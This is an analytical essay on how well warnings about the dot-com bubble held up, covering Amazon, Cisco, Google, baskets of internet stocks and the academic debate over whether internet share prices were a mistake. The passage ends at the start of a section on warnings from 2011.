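On 20 March the financial weekly Barron's published a different kind of warning, based on companies' cash. A research firm had compared the cash held by 207 internet companies with the rate at which they were spending it. A company with $30 million that loses $5 million a month, for example, will run out in six months. The firm calculated that 51 of the 207 would run out within a year. This forecast required no view about fundamental value, and unlike most warnings about bubbles, it could be checked by anyone within twelve months. But a company with a high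 share price can sell new shares and carry on, so the forecast partly depended on investors losing confidence, which an article like this one can encourage.

On 28 March even Cohen became slightly more cautious. She told Goldman Sachs clients that technology shares were no longer undervalued, and cut her recommended portfolio allocation to shares from 70% to 65%. Within weeks the Nasdaq fell 33% in ten trading sessions, according to Crossing Wall Street's *The Nasdaq Plunge 15 Years On* (2015).

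| Warning | Nasdaq at the time | Further rise to the peak | Low of October 2002, against warning level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenspan, December 1996 | 1,300 | 288% | 14% below |
| The Economist, April 1998 | 1,870 | 170% | 40% below |
| Greenspan, January 1999 | 2,415 | 109% | 54% below |
| Buffett, November 1999 | 3,390 | 49% | 67% below |
| Siegel, March 2000 | 4,707 | None | 76% below |

Scores improve down the table partly because prices were rising. If someone had repeated Greenspan's question word for word every month, it would have scored better nearly every time. But the arguments also became more specific. In 1996 the pessimists had a ratio for the whole market that had been a rough guide over ten years. By March 2000 they could name companies, state the profits those companies needed, and say which ones would run out of money.

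## Judging Amazon, Cisco, Google and others, 1999 to 2005

An index averages its winners and losers, so someone who warned about internet shares in 1999 could be right about the sector and badly wrong about a company in it. Amazon is the best-known example. At the time, it sold books, music and films online at a loss, and analysts disagreed widely about its value. In December 1998, according to The Motley Fool's *Fools on "Amazon.bomb"* (1999), one analyst expected its shares to reach $133 within a year and another expected $16. The shares passed $133 within weeks, then fell below $16 in September 2001.

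### Barron's and "Amazon.bomb"

On 31 May 1999 Barron's put the face of Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, on a cartoon bomb under the headline "Amazon.bomb". The article called him "just another middleman", as quoted in Commoncog's *How Amazon Survived the Dotcom Bust*. Its writer, Jacqueline Doherty, expected publishers to sell directly to readers, Walmart to compete online, and customers eventually to download their books and music. Barron's thought the shares were worth $25 at most, according to Internet News' *High-Flyers Feel Pull of Gravity*. They were trading at about $119, down from $221 in April.

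Amazon's defenders at the investment website The Motley Fool replied that this competition had been obvious for two years, and that Barron's had kept pointing it out while the shares soared. They also defended Amazon for reporting results without the cost of writing down the companies it had bought. They had a point, because a write-down uses no cash, but Amazon's operations lost about $350 million in 1999 even without that cost.

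Amazon has since split its shares, so that one share from May 1999 is now 40. In today's shares the warning level was $2.97. The price rose another 80% to its peak in December 1999, then fell 94% by September 2001. Inflation Tool's month-end prices show what happened to someone who ignored the article and kept the shares:

- After one year they had lost 19%.
- After five years they were again down 19%.
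- After ten years they had gained 31%.
- After 25 years they had 59 times their money.

The $25 estimate is about 63 cents when adjusted for later stock splits. Amazon fell below that price in 2001 and was still below it at the end of the year, so Barron's can fairly claim that investors eventually accepted its valuation. Anyone who then bought at 63 cents had about 400 times their money by November 2026. Barron's was also right about much of the competition. Walmart sold online, and people downloaded books, though often to devices they had bought from Amazon.

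A Bloomberg column that BNN Bloomberg (2019) carried on the article's twentieth anniversary credits Barron's for its wider warning about technology shares, which was early but correct. A reader who sold every internet share in May 1999 because of that warning would have avoided many bankruptcies but missed Amazon's later gains.

### Ravi Suria and Amazon's cash

In June 2000 Ravi Suria, a convertible bond analyst at the investment bank Lehman Brothers, questioned whether Amazon could pay its debts. In 18 months Amazon had sold about $1.9 billion of convertible bonds, which are loans that the lender can exchange for a fixed number of shares. *Street eyes Amazon's credit* (Richtmyer, 2000) reports Suria's calculation that over 13 quarters Amazon had received $2.9 billion from customers and $2.8 billion from investors, so it had needed 95 cents of new finance for every dollar of sales. Suria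 called Amazon's credit "extremely weak and deteriorating" and told investors to avoid the bonds.

Amazon's spokesman called Suria's analysis "pure hogwash". The company had more than $1 billion in the bank and expected its operations to bring in cash over the rest of the year. Bezos, who complained that Suria had not phoned first, said the report predicted that Amazon would run out of money by about December (E-Commerce Times' *Angry Bezos Blasts Analyst Report*). Suria later said he had expected trouble in the first half of 2001.

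Amazon's cash and securities did rise, from $1,009 million in March 2000 to $1,101 million in December. In February 2001, *Revisiting Amazon's Liquidity Issues* (Suria, Tung and Kim, 2001) replied that the right measure was working capital, not cash, because a retailer can raise its cash balance for a while by taking longer to pay its suppliers. Working capital is cash, inventory and other short-term assets minus the bills due within a year. Between March and December, Amazon's short-term assets grew 7% and its short-term bills grew 72%, so its working capital fell from $704 million to $386 million.

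The choice of months exaggerates the decline, because a retailer normally owes its suppliers the most just after Christmas. Amazon's working capital was $273 million in December 1999, so it rose over the full year. But in February 2000 Amazon borrowed €690 million (about $680 million) by selling convertible bonds. Without that money, and with everything else unchanged, its working capital at the end of 2000 would have been about −$290 million.

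Amazon therefore came fairly close to serious trouble. It sold those bonds about a month before the Nasdaq peaked, and by the summer few investors wanted to lend to unprofitable internet companies. If Amazon had waited six months, it might have gone bankrupt, and Suria might now be known for predicting it.

Suria and colleagues expected Amazon's cash and securities to fall by $975 million in 2001, to $125 million. Losses, interest, restructuring and new equipment accounted for only about $425 million of this. Most of the rest came from their assumptions that nervous suppliers would demand faster payment and that Amazon would need more inventory. The prediction about suppliers could have been self-fulfilling, since a supplier who believed the report had a good reason to ask for payment sooner.

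The squeeze did not happen. Amazon ended 2001 with $997 million in cash and securities, and made its first quarterly profit, of $5 million. Under the heading "Where Could We Go Wrong?", the report had listed developments that could prove its forecast wrong: an end to cash operating losses for the whole of 2001, a large cut in investment, and new money from partners, other investors or the markets. Amazon cut jobs and greatly reduced its operating losses, spent about $50 million on equipment instead of the more than $120 million the report had assumed, and sold $100 million of shares to America Online. Suria had understood what Amazon needed to do to survive, but thought it was unlikely to do enough.

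His prediction about the business was a false alarm, but the shares fell as if he had been right. They dropped 19% on the day of the June report, closing at $33.88, or $1.69 adjusted for later stock splits. From that close, they fell 58% over the next year and were down 82% at their low in September 2001. They were still down 3% after five years, but had more than tripled after ten and were worth 130 times as much after 25.

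Suria's advice was about Amazon's bonds, though, and Lehman's share analysts still rated the shares "Market Perform" in February 2001. One of the main bonds fell from $75 to $58 on the day of his first report and to $44 by the following January, so his advice looked excellent for seven months. But Amazon never defaulted. An investor who bought at $58 and held the bond, which was due in 2009, until repayment earned roughly 13% a year, while American shares lost money over the same period.

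### Cisco, Microsoft, Yahoo and eBay

Cisco, which made the equipment that directs internet traffic, had none of Amazon's financial problems. It was very profitable, and its customers were building the internet. On 27 March 2000 its shares closed at $80.06, and it passed Microsoft to become the world's most valuable company, according to Barchart. Fortune (2026) puts Cisco's market value at more than $500 billion that month and around $60 billion in October 2002.

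The optimists were right about Cisco's business. Its yearly profit rose from $2.7 billion in 2000 to $7.8 billion in 2010, or about 11% a year through two recessions. But profit would have had to grow at least 24% a year to justify the stock's price of more than 100 times profit. Jeremy Siegel's warning about Cisco, two weeks before the peak, therefore did not depend on anything going wrong at the company.

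Cisco did not close above its 2000 peak until 10 December 2025, when investors were excited about equipment for AI data centres. According to Inflation Tool's figures, someone who had bought at the peak was still down 27% in mid-January 2026, after adjusting for inflation and counting dividends. By May, with the shares at a record $119, that investor had made a small real profit after 26 years.

Microsoft's case was similar but milder. Its shares peaked in the last days of 1999 and did not regain that price until October 2016, though dividends let investors break even sooner. By 2010 its yearly profit had doubled to almost $19 billion, but its shares still cost less than half their peak price. An investor who foresaw that Microsoft would remain one of the most profitable companies in the world could have lost money on it for over a decade.

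Yahoo's shares never regained their peak of January 2000. In 2010 the company earned about $1.2 billion, roughly 22 times as much as when its shares peaked. That growth would normally count as a great success, but on the middle assumptions used earlier, the peak price had required earnings of $10.8 billion. Verizon bought Yahoo's websites in 2017 for about $4.5 billion. By then most of Yahoo's value lay in a stake in the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Yahoo had bought the stake in 2005, so nobody valuing the company in 2000 could have known about it.

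eBay, the online auction site, recovered much faster. It lost 47% in 2000, but yearly returns from Total Real Returns show that by the end of 2003 its shares were worth twice as much as at the end of 1999, which also put them above their peak of March 2000. Its worst fall came later. Between December 2004 and March 2009 the shares lost 83%, more than in the dot-com crash. Someone who called eBay a bubble in March 2000 looked right for more than three years and then wrong, while the same warning in December 2004 would have been excellent.

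Amazon passed its 1999 peak in October 2009. Elfenbein (2010), in *Amazon Makes New All-Time High*, calculates that someone who had bought at the peak was 57% ahead by November 2010, after having been down 95%. This investor had been right about the company, but probably few people held on through the loss.

### Google's flotation

Google went public in August 2004, when many investors still remembered their losses. It planned to sell shares for $108 to $135 each, using an auction so that investors' bids would set the price, rather than banks' favours to their clients. On 18 August it cut the range to $85 to $95, which CNN/Money's *Google slashes IPO target* (2004) presented as a sign of weak demand, and that evening it set the price at $85. Existing shareholders also decided to sell fewer shares.

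The cut was weaker evidence about Google than it seemed. Ten of the 16 companies that went public that month had also priced their shares below the planned range, CBS News reported, and the Nasdaq was falling. Google's founders had made matters worse by giving Playboy an interview that drew questions from the regulator.

Some analysts thought Google's shares were too expensive even at $85. The research firm Janco Partners put their fair value closer to $76, according to Internet News' *Google Cleared for Takeoff*. At $85, Google cost 65 times its expected profit for 2004 and 36 times the forecast for 2005, while Yahoo cost 83 and 60 times. Google therefore looked cheap beside Yahoo, but this was little reassurance to anyone who thought Yahoo was overpriced. When trading opened at $100, Chris Winfield, who ran a search marketing firm, said he loved Google but was staying out because he expected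 Microsoft and Yahoo to take some of its customers (Internet News' *Google's IPO Jumps to $100 at Open*).

An essay on Econlib (2004) made the boldest argument. If a company keeps 4% of its sales as profit and investors pay 25 times profit, its market value equals its yearly sales (0.04 × 25 = 1). On this reasoning, Google was worth its yearly sales of $2.26 billion, not the $36 billion that the original price range implied.

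The multiplication is correct, but a 4% margin is closer to a supermarket's than to Google's. Each additional advertisement cost Google very little, and in 2005 the company earned almost $1.5 billion on sales of $6.1 billion, a margin of 24%. At the essay's multiple of 25, that profit justified a value of about $37 billion, enough to support the price the essay had rejected about 16 months earlier. In 2004, Google's accounts already showed a margin well above 4%, so the mistake could be found without hindsight.

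By the end of 2005 Google's shares cost $415, about 83 times that year's profit per share. eBay had just agreed to pay $2.6 billion for the internet telephone company Skype, and commentators began to discuss a new internet bubble. They had reason to worry about eBay, which later wrote off more than $1 billion of that purchase. Google's shares fell to $257 in the banking crisis of 2008, 38% below their 2005 closing price, but returned to $415 within a year.

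### The calls compared

The table applies the scoring rule to the calls on individual companies. The figures in brackets are approximate S&P 500 returns, including dividends. None of the three companies paid a dividend in these periods. Amazon's share prices are adjusted for later stock splits, but Google's are not.

| Call | Warning level | Further rise | Lasting fall below warning level | After five years (market) | After ten years (market) |
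|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barron's on Amazon, May 1999 | $2.97 | 80% in six months | Yes, for seven years | −19% (−7%) | +31% (−16%) |
| Siegel on Cisco, March 2000 | About $66 | 21% in two weeks | Yes, for about 25 years | −72% (−4%) | −61% (+1%) |
| Suria on Amazon, June 2000 | $1.69 | 23% in two months | Yes, for two and a half years | −3% (−11%) | +222% (−14%) |
| Critics of Google's flotation, August 2004 | $85 | 773% in 39 months | No | +420% (+1%) | +1,290% (+123%) |
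| "New internet bubble", applied to Google, end of 2005 | $415 | 79% in 22 months | No | +43% (+12%) | +270% (+102%) |

Both calls on Amazon were good for traders but terrible for anyone who sold and never bought back. Suria's five-year score also depends on whether it is measured from the price before the call or after it. A reader who somehow sold at the previous evening's $42 avoided a 21% loss over five years, which was worse than the market's result. A reader who sold at the close on the day of the call would have done better over the same period by keeping the shares than by buying the index.

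Siegel's call is the only one that looks right at both five and ten years. It was also the only one of the three from 1999 and 2000 that was compatible with the company succeeding. Barron's expected competitors to defeat Amazon and Suria expected creditors to squeeze it. Both were wrong about the business, even though its shares collapsed. This seems to favour warnings based on the growth a price requires over warnings based on how a company might fail. But the Econlib essay also relied on arithmetic, and it did badly because it assumed that an exceptional company would earn an ordinary profit margin.

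### Equal sums in twenty internet companies

Amazon and Google are easy to remember because they succeeded, so a fairer test needs a list made at the time that includes companies that later failed. Merrill Lynch's *Amendment No. 5 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (1999) provides one. The bank was creating a fund called Internet HOLDRs, and on 31 August 1999 it chose 20 of the largest and most heavily traded internet companies, without judging whether they were good investments. The list included America Online, Yahoo, Amazon, eBay and the travel website Priceline. It also included At Home, Exodus and PSINet, which all went bankrupt in 2001.

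Suppose an investor put $1,000 into each company at the end of 1999 and never sold. Total Real Returns gives yearly returns for Amazon, eBay and Priceline (now Booking). The table counts the other 17 as complete losses, but several of them found buyers at decent prices, so the totals are minimums. The table also gives totals for a start one year later, ignoring that a few of the companies had merged by then.

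| Value of each $1 in autumn 2026 | Bought at the end of 1999 | Bought at the end of 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $68 | $333 |
| eBay | $21 | $39 |
| Priceline | $14 | $488 |
| All 20 companies | $5.10 | $43 |
| Without Amazon | $1.80 | $28 |
| Without Amazon and Priceline | $1.20 | $2.20 |

The investor who started at the end of 1999 turned $20,000 into about $102,000, of which $68,000 came from Amazon. By the end of 2025 the basket was worth about 4.7 times its cost, while the S&P 500 with dividends had returned about 7.5 times. Even with Amazon, one of the best shares in history, the basket probably did worse than an ordinary index fund, unless the other 17 companies together returned far more than seems likely.

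Buying at the end of 2000 instead of a year earlier made the result more than eight times as large. Most of that difference comes from Priceline, which lost 97% in 2000, so the same money bought 36 times as many shares. But Priceline by then looked like a company about to disappear, and few investors would have put as much into it as into America Online. The fund didn't either. It weighted companies roughly by market value, with almost 40% in America Online and Yahoo, 11% in Amazon and 5% in Priceline. The fund's units sold for $108.25 in September 1999 and fell as low as $21.32 in 2001, according to a later filing by the Internet HOLDRS Trust.

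Two other baskets give similar results. Rekenthaler's *Should You Buy and Hold an Artificial Intelligence Portfolio?* tracks equal investments in 23 internet companies from March 1999 to February 2024, moving the money into an index fund when a company was bought out. The basket beat inflation but not the American market. Of a wider list of 35 companies, 25 lost money, and only Amazon returned more than ten times the original investment. Rekenthaler also notes that most of today's internet giants are missing because they were founded or went public later, so an investor who was right about the internet in 1999 still couldn't buy shares in Google.

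Returns are worst when measured from a date close to the peak. City A.M.'s *How many of Amazon's peers from the dotcom boom exist today?* follows up on the 207 loss-making companies whose cash Barron's had examined in March 2000. Only 33 were still independent in June 2017, and £1,000 spread equally across the list had become £576, compared with £1,346 in a world index. The article gives the total without Amazon as £322, which cannot be right. Less than £5 of the £1,000 was in Amazon, and its price rose about fourteenfold in dollars, so removing it should have left roughly £500.

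These baskets also make it possible to judge "Amazon.bomb" with less hindsight. Suppose an investor in May 1999 required a return of 10% a year and knew what Amazon shares would cost 25 years later. That investor could have paid about $650 for a share, when the market price was $119. If Amazon had only two possible futures, this one and complete failure, an 18% chance of success justified the market price. The $25 in Barron's implied a chance of about 4%.

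Only one of Merrill Lynch's 20 companies (5%) and one of Rekenthaler's 35 (3%) did this well from a 1999 starting price. By those frequencies, Barron's estimate was closer than the market's, and was a reasonable bet that lost. But Amazon was already the leading online shop, with millions of customers, and surely had better odds than an average company on either list. The whole disagreement about its price was over whether its chance was 5% or 18%, and it is difficult to see how anyone could have settled that in 1999.

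## Economists dispute whether internet share prices had been a mistake, 2000 to 2023

Between March 2000 and October 2002 the Nasdaq fell 78%. People who bought near the top did badly for many years. Economists still argue about whether those buyers misjudged the facts available to them or made a reasonable bet that lost. The best-known opponents, Eugene Fama and Robert Shiller, shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics.

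### Fama against Shiller

Shiller's objection to efficient markets is older than the internet boom. If a share price is a forecast of future dividends, it should vary less than the dividends do, just as a sensible weather forecaster rarely predicts record temperatures, but prices vary much more. Richard Thaler, summarising the argument for Chicago Booth Review, said that prices fluctuate too much for any rational process to explain. On this view, the internet boom was an unusually large example of these fluctuations, and social contagion explains its size.

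Fama gave two replies in the same conversation. The first was that Shiller's calculation assumed investors always require the same return, but a change in the required return can move prices a long way even if dividends don't change. The second was a statistical test. If prices strayed from fundamental value and later returned, some of the changes would cancel out over long periods, and the variance of five-year price changes would be less than five times the variance of one-year changes. Fama says there is no such cancelling in the data. But a century contains only 20 separate five-year periods, so this test could easily miss errors that take a decade to correct.

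Fama wants "a systematic way of identifying" bubbles, by which he means a way to predict that the rise will end. Greenwood and colleagues tried to find one using data on whole industries. Fama regards Palm and the CUBA fund as curiosities, and he and Thaler have argued about whether such cases are isolated or signs of wider mispricing. Thaler replies that these are the few cases in which anyone can check a price against a known value, and that the prices were wrong.

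Fama doesn't claim that markets are perfectly efficient. He is most troubled by momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently risen to keep rising for a while, because it is systematic and he can't explain it by risk. This concession is larger than it seems, since Shiller's contagion would produce roughly the same pattern while prices are rising.

Fama also defended internet prices directly. In *Interview with Eugene Fama* (Clement, 2007), he estimated that about 1.4 companies as successful as Microsoft would have justified the value of all internet shares. That sounds like a small number for a technology that many people expected to transform business.

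The estimate looks low for the peak. Ofek and Richardson's *DotCom Mania* gives figures for 320 internet companies that imply a total value of about $1.2 trillion at the end of February 2000, around 2.6 times the value of Microsoft, whose own share price was also high. For investors to earn 10% a year, the $1.2 trillion had to grow to about $3.2 trillion by 2010. At the end of that year, Amazon, eBay, Yahoo and Priceline were together worth roughly $160 billion.

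More recently, according to Stansberry Research's *The 'Father of Modern Finance' Talks Today's Economy*, Fama has said that the dot-com era can't count as a mistake because the industry created so much of today's wealth. This is a good argument that investing in the internet was worthwhile for society, but a weaker defence of the share prices, because much of the wealth came from companies such as Google and Facebook, which were not on the stock market in 2000.

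### How uncertainty raises a fair price

Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, two finance professors at the University of Chicago, made the most careful case against the word "bubble". Like Schwartz and Moon during the boom, they argued that uncertainty about a young company makes its shares worth more. In *Was There A Nasdaq Bubble In The Late 1990s?* (2004), they also estimated how much uncertainty was needed to justify the Nasdaq's peak, and judged the amount high but plausible.

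The constant-growth formula shows the mechanism. For example, investors might require an 8% return on a share that will pay a $1 dividend next year. They expect the dividend to grow by an average of 5% a year, but think two growth rates are equally likely.

| Possible growth rates | Fair price at each rate | Average of the two prices |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for certain | $33 | $33 |
| 4% or 6% | $25 or $50 | $37.50 |
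| 3% or 7% | $20 or $100 | $60 |
| 2.5% or 7.5% | $18 or $200 | $109 |

Average growth is the same in every row, but the price rises because growth compounds, so two extra percentage points of growth add $67 to the fair price while two fewer subtract only $13. An analyst who put the average growth rate of 5% into the formula would wrongly conclude that a $60 share cost almost twice its fundamental value.

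The effect is much weaker when investors require a higher return. At 10%, growth of 3% or 7% gives an average price of $24, compared with $20 if growth is certain to be 5%. Uncertainty then adds 19% to the price instead of 80%. Pástor and Veronesi accordingly find that uncertainty matters most when the equity premium is low. (The equity premium is the extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds.)

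This can also explain a crash. If investors who paid $60 learn that growth will be 3%, the price falls by two thirds to $20, even though they made no error in paying $60.

The last row of the table shows the weakness of the argument, which is that a little more uncertainty will justify almost any price. Pástor and Veronesi's model limits this somewhat, because competitors eventually remove a company's unusual profits. The two economists also offer a way to check whether investors really were so uncertain. If they were, every piece of news should have changed their estimates a lot and prices should have swung wildly, as Nasdaq prices did. But prices would also swing wildly if buyers were following each other, so this check can't distinguish between the two explanations.

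A basket of companies is a better test. If each company's luck had been independent, good and bad luck would mostly have cancelled out across the sector, and buyers of the whole basket would have earned about the return they required. But Merrill Lynch's 20 companies probably did worse than an ordinary index fund, even with Amazon among them. Either buyers had overestimated average growth, or the whole sector shared bad luck, for example because competition turned out to be fiercer than anyone could have known. I don't think the second explanation can be ruled out, because there was only one internet boom and a single outcome is weak evidence of what the odds were, but the first requires fewer coincidences.

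### A rise and fall without irrationality

Pástor and Veronesi (2007), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, went further with a model in which a new technology's shares rise and then fall even though investors never make a mistake. In the model, a new technology appears in an economy that runs on an old one, and nobody knows whether it will make the economy more or less productive. Converting everything at once would be too risky, so a few small companies try it while everyone else watches. If the results are good enough, the whole economy switches and can't switch back.

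While the trial is small, a failure hurts only those companies, and investors who hold many other shares barely notice. They accept a fairly low return for this risk, and good news about the technology pushes the shares up. Once large-scale adoption becomes likely, everybody's wealth starts to depend on the same technology. Its shares would then do badly just when everything else does, so investors require a higher return to hold them. At some point the effect of this higher required return outweighs the good news, and prices fall.

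Under the constant-growth formula, if good news raises expected growth from 5% to 6% and the required return is 8%, the price of the $1-dividend share rises from $33 to $50. If adoption then becomes likely enough to raise the required return to 10%, the price halves to $25, even though investors still expect faster growth than they did at the start.

Investors in the model can't predict the fall because they don't know which technologies the economy will adopt. Across 50,000 simulated histories, they earned, on average, exactly the returns they expected. The rise and fall appears only when Pástor and Veronesi select the histories that ended in adoption. Historians of technology booms make the same selection, because they study railways and the internet and forget most of the inventions that failed.

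The model makes testable predictions about risk. One concerns beta, which measures how far a share tends to move when the market moves by 1%. The Nasdaq's beta against shares on the older American exchanges doubled from 1.0 to 2.0 between 1997 and mid-2002, much as it did in the model's simulations. Pástor and Veronesi also tested the model on American railroads before the Civil War. Track grew from 9,021 miles in 1850 to 30,626 in 1860, and the first railroad bridge over the Mississippi opened in 1856. Railroad shares became more sensitive to the market during the 1850s and fell further than other shares up to 1857. But there was also a banking panic in 1857, which could have caused much of this by itself.

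There are other reasons to doubt that the model explains the internet crash. In the simulations, the value of the new companies rises fivefold and then falls by half, whereas the Nasdaq fell by more than three quarters. Pástor and Veronesi date the internet's large-scale adoption to 2002 partly because share prices stopped falling that year, so the timing of the low can't also count as support for the model. Productivity growth is better evidence because it doesn't depend on share prices, and it rose from 1% a year in 2002 to 2.5% in 2004. The speed of the fall is harder to explain, as it is difficult to name anything that made the internet's adoption so much more likely in the ten trading days to 14 April 2000, when the Nasdaq lost about 27% of its value.

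### Why pessimists did not bring prices down

Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson, both at New York University, defended the word "bubble" by describing how prices could stay too high even though many investors knew they were. Suppose five people each want at most one share of a company, and value it at $100, $80, $60, $40 and $20. If only two shares are for sale, the price can be $80, because the two most optimistic people buy them. The other three think that is too high, but their opinions don't affect the price unless they can sell short. If two more shares come on the market, the price has to fall to $40 for all four to sell, even though nobody has changed their mind about the company.

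Ofek and Richardson found several signs of this. Institutions such as pension funds held 26% of the typical internet company, compared with 40% of other companies, so individuals owned a larger share of internet companies. Internet companies' share prices also rose more on their first day of trading when there were few large trades, which suggests that individuals were doing most of the buying. The median first-day rise was 125% for companies with few large trades and 27% for those with many.

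The extra shares in the example represent those released when lock-ups expire. When a company goes public, its founders, employees and early backers usually agree not to sell for six months. Internet companies typically sold less than a fifth of their shares when they went public, so the end of a lock-up could multiply the number for sale. Ofek and Richardson found that prices then fell by as much as 33% relative to the sector over six months. They suggest that the extraordinary number of lock-ups that expired in 2000 helped to burst the bubble.

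Schultz (2006), in *Downward Sloping Demand Curves, the Supply of Shares*, tested that last step on 456 internet companies, whose shares lost 58% on average in the five weeks after the Nasdaq's peak. If newly released shares had caused the collapse, companies whose lock-ups were still in force should have lost less than the others, but they lost more. Schultz agrees that expiries affected individual companies, whose shares fell by about 7% relative to the market in the six days up to the expiry date, but this is far too little to explain the crash. Ofek and Richardson suggest in their paper that falls in some companies' shares destroyed confidence in the rest. They could say this in reply to Schultz, but it is much harder to test.

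Economists also disagree about how difficult it was to short internet shares. An investor can bet against a share without borrowing it, by buying an option to sell it at a fixed price and selling someone else an option to buy it at that price. If borrowing is hard, option prices should imply a lower share price than the stock market does. Ofek and Richardson found such a gap in 36% of the internet cases they checked in February 2000. They also found it in 24% of the cases for other companies, most of which were easy to borrow, which makes the measurements look noisy. Battalio and Schultz, in *Options and the Bubble*, used prices recorded during the trading day and found almost no gap. They conclude that the public could have bet against internet shares cheaply. Christopher Geczy, David Musto and Adam Reed examined share lending directly and also found that investors could have shorted internet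 shares, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *You Could Have Shorted Dot Coms, You Just Didn't*.

Hedge funds are free to sell short, but Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, found that they held large amounts of technology shares during the boom. The funds reduced their holdings of particular shares before those shares fell, and so avoided much of the crash. This suggests that they thought prices were too high but expected them to go higher. It counts against the reply Fama might make, that if pessimists could have sold short and mostly didn't, they had no good reason to. The evidence comes from a single boom, though, and some of the funds' good timing may have been luck.

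### Sumner's hundred assets

Scott Sumner objects to the word "bubble" on practical grounds. He argues that calling something a bubble means advising people not to own it, so the word is useful only if people who follow that advice end up richer. He would change his mind if funds that invested using bubble theories consistently beat index funds. He doesn't try to prove that internet prices were right. On Econlib in January 2018, he admitted that the efficient-market hypothesis explains the crashes of 1987 and 2000 to 2002 poorly, and said that economists should simply keep quiet about such puzzles.

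In August 2023 he illustrated this with a thought experiment, again on Econlib, in which an economist's bubble calls were right 99% of the time but still made terrible advice. Tyler Cowen had called Bitcoin a bubble when it cost $30, and it had since risen about a thousandfold. Sumner imagined that Cowen had also called 99 other assets bubbles, and that all of those had become worthless. Someone who ignored Cowen and put $30 into each of the 100 assets would have spent $3,000 and ended up with about $30,000, all of it in Bitcoin. Someone who sold $30 of each asset short would have gained $2,970 on the 99 failures and lost $29,970 on Bitcoin.

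One of Sumner's readers, who signed as Rajat, pointed out that the investor has to own the winner. He imagined a basket that held an inferior imitation of Bitcoin instead of Bitcoin itself, along with a safer asset such as Sydney property. If the property doubled and everything else in the basket became worthless, the investor would lose 98%. Sumner conceded that his own example was "rather artificial" and works best when all the assets are as speculative as Bitcoin.

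The number of winners matters just as much. Suppose each of 1,000 speculative assets either rises a thousandfold or becomes worthless, and an investor puts $30 into each of 100 picked at random.

| Winners among the 1,000 assets | Average final value of $3,000 | Chance of picking no winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,000 | 90% |
| 3 | $9,000 | 73% |
| 10 | $30,000 | 35% |

Sumner's tenfold gain matches the bottom row, and even there about a third of investors lose everything. An S&P 500 index fund would have turned $3,000 into roughly $10,000 over the same ten years. So if there were three winners or fewer, Cowen's advice to stay away would have been good on average, and excellent for most people who took it.

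The thought experiment shows that counting correct calls is a bad way to score a forecaster. But it assumes there are enough winners, so it can't show that bubble calls are useless. The real internet baskets suggest there weren't enough winners in 1999.

Sumner's proposed test of comparing funds is fairer, but hard to pass. A fund that bets against a boom can lose its clients before it is proved right, as Asness and Liew nearly did. Its failure would show that bubbles are hard to profit from, not that they don't exist. Sumner would probably answer that the concept of a bubble is useless to investors if nobody can profit from one. That answer would overlook savers who have no clients to lose and only want to know whether to hold less of an asset.

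### The Nasdaq after 27 years

Sumner has also defended the prices themselves. In *Was the 1999-2000 tech "bubble" a bubble?* (TheMoneyIllusion, July 2018), he objected to judging the boom by its peak, which lasted only a few days. People had called the Nasdaq a bubble from mid-1999 to mid-2000, and he took 3,500 as a typical level for that period, which is fair because it is close to the index's average over the year. By July 2018 the index was at about 7,500.

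Sumner's critics replied that government bonds had yielded more than 6% in 2000 and were much safer. The Nasdaq's rise from 3,500 to 7,500 amounts to only 4.2% a year before dividends. Sumner answered that bonds had done unexpectedly well because interest rates collapsed, partly because of slow economic growth. He thought that if the economy had grown as fast as investors expected in 2000, the Nasdaq would have been near 10,000, and 3,500 would have been a rational price.

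A reader who signed as dlr gave the best reply. Lower interest rates raise the value of shares too, so Nasdaq investors had enjoyed the same luck and still done badly. Small American companies had faced the same slow growth, yet their shares returned 5.5% a year after inflation from December 1999 to December 2017, against 1.5% for the Nasdaq. The Nasdaq had also fallen much further. This reply is stronger than Sumner's argument because it doesn't depend on guessing how the economy might have grown.

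The Nasdaq has since done much better. It passed 10,000 in June 2020 and stood at 24,187 on 4 December 2026, after two months of falling AI share prices.

| Investment | Held until | Return a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq at 3,500, December 1999 | 4 December 2026 | 7.4%, or about 8% with dividends |
| Nasdaq at its peak of 5,049, March 2000 | 4 December 2026 | 6.0%, or just under 7% with dividends |
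| S&P 500, end of 1999 | End of 2025 | About 8% with dividends |
| 30-year government bond, December 1999 | Repayment in 2029 | A little over 6% |
| Short-term government bills, end of 1999 | Late 2026 | About 2% |

The bond's figure is slightly too high, because its owner had to reinvest the interest at lower rates. Someone who bought the Nasdaq at 3,500 has therefore beaten bonds and roughly matched the wider market. Even someone who bought at the peak has probably done a little better than the bondholder, though worse than the S&P 500. But the buyer at 3,500 was down 68% in October 2002 and didn't break even, before dividends, until 2013.

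These figures compare a very patient investor's return with the returns on the alternatives. They don't settle whether 3,500 was above fundamental value in December 1999, which depends on what people could reasonably expect at the time. The 2026 index includes the profits of companies that didn't exist then, and index investors had to buy those companies at the market price when they joined the index. The comparison also depends on the end date. A purchase at 3,500 had earned 4.2% a year when Sumner defended it and 7.4% a year by December 2026. A further fall of about 40% in the Nasdaq would reduce its return to that of the bond.

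## Social networks and the "second tech bubble", 2007 to 2022

Social networks were the next companies to be called a "bubble". Facebook, founded in February 2004, became the largest. On 24 October 2007 Microsoft (2007) announced that it would buy a stake in Facebook for $240 million, at a price that valued the whole company at $15 billion. That was about 100 times Facebook's revenue for the year, and The Write News' *Microsoft Buys Tiny Stake in Facebook For $240 Million* (2007) said it was hard to see how Microsoft had not overpaid.

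Besides shares, the deal gave Microsoft the right to sell Facebook's advertising outside the United States and helped keep Google away. The $15 billion valuation may therefore have been more than Microsoft thought Facebook was worth.

Still, Facebook needed less profit to justify the price than the multiple suggests. A buyer who wanted 10% a year for ten years, and expected to sell at 30 times profit, needed Facebook to earn about $1.3 billion in 2017. Google, which also made its money from online advertising, already earned three times that in 2007. Facebook went on to earn $15.9 billion in 2017.

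The critics looked right at first. In 2009 the Russian investment firm DST bought into Facebook at a valuation of $10 billion, a third less than Microsoft's, according to *The Next Bubble* (2011) by the entrepreneur Steve Blank. But Microsoft had paid about $7.40 a share, adjusted for later splits, and five years after its purchase the shares cost $23.

### The warnings of 2011

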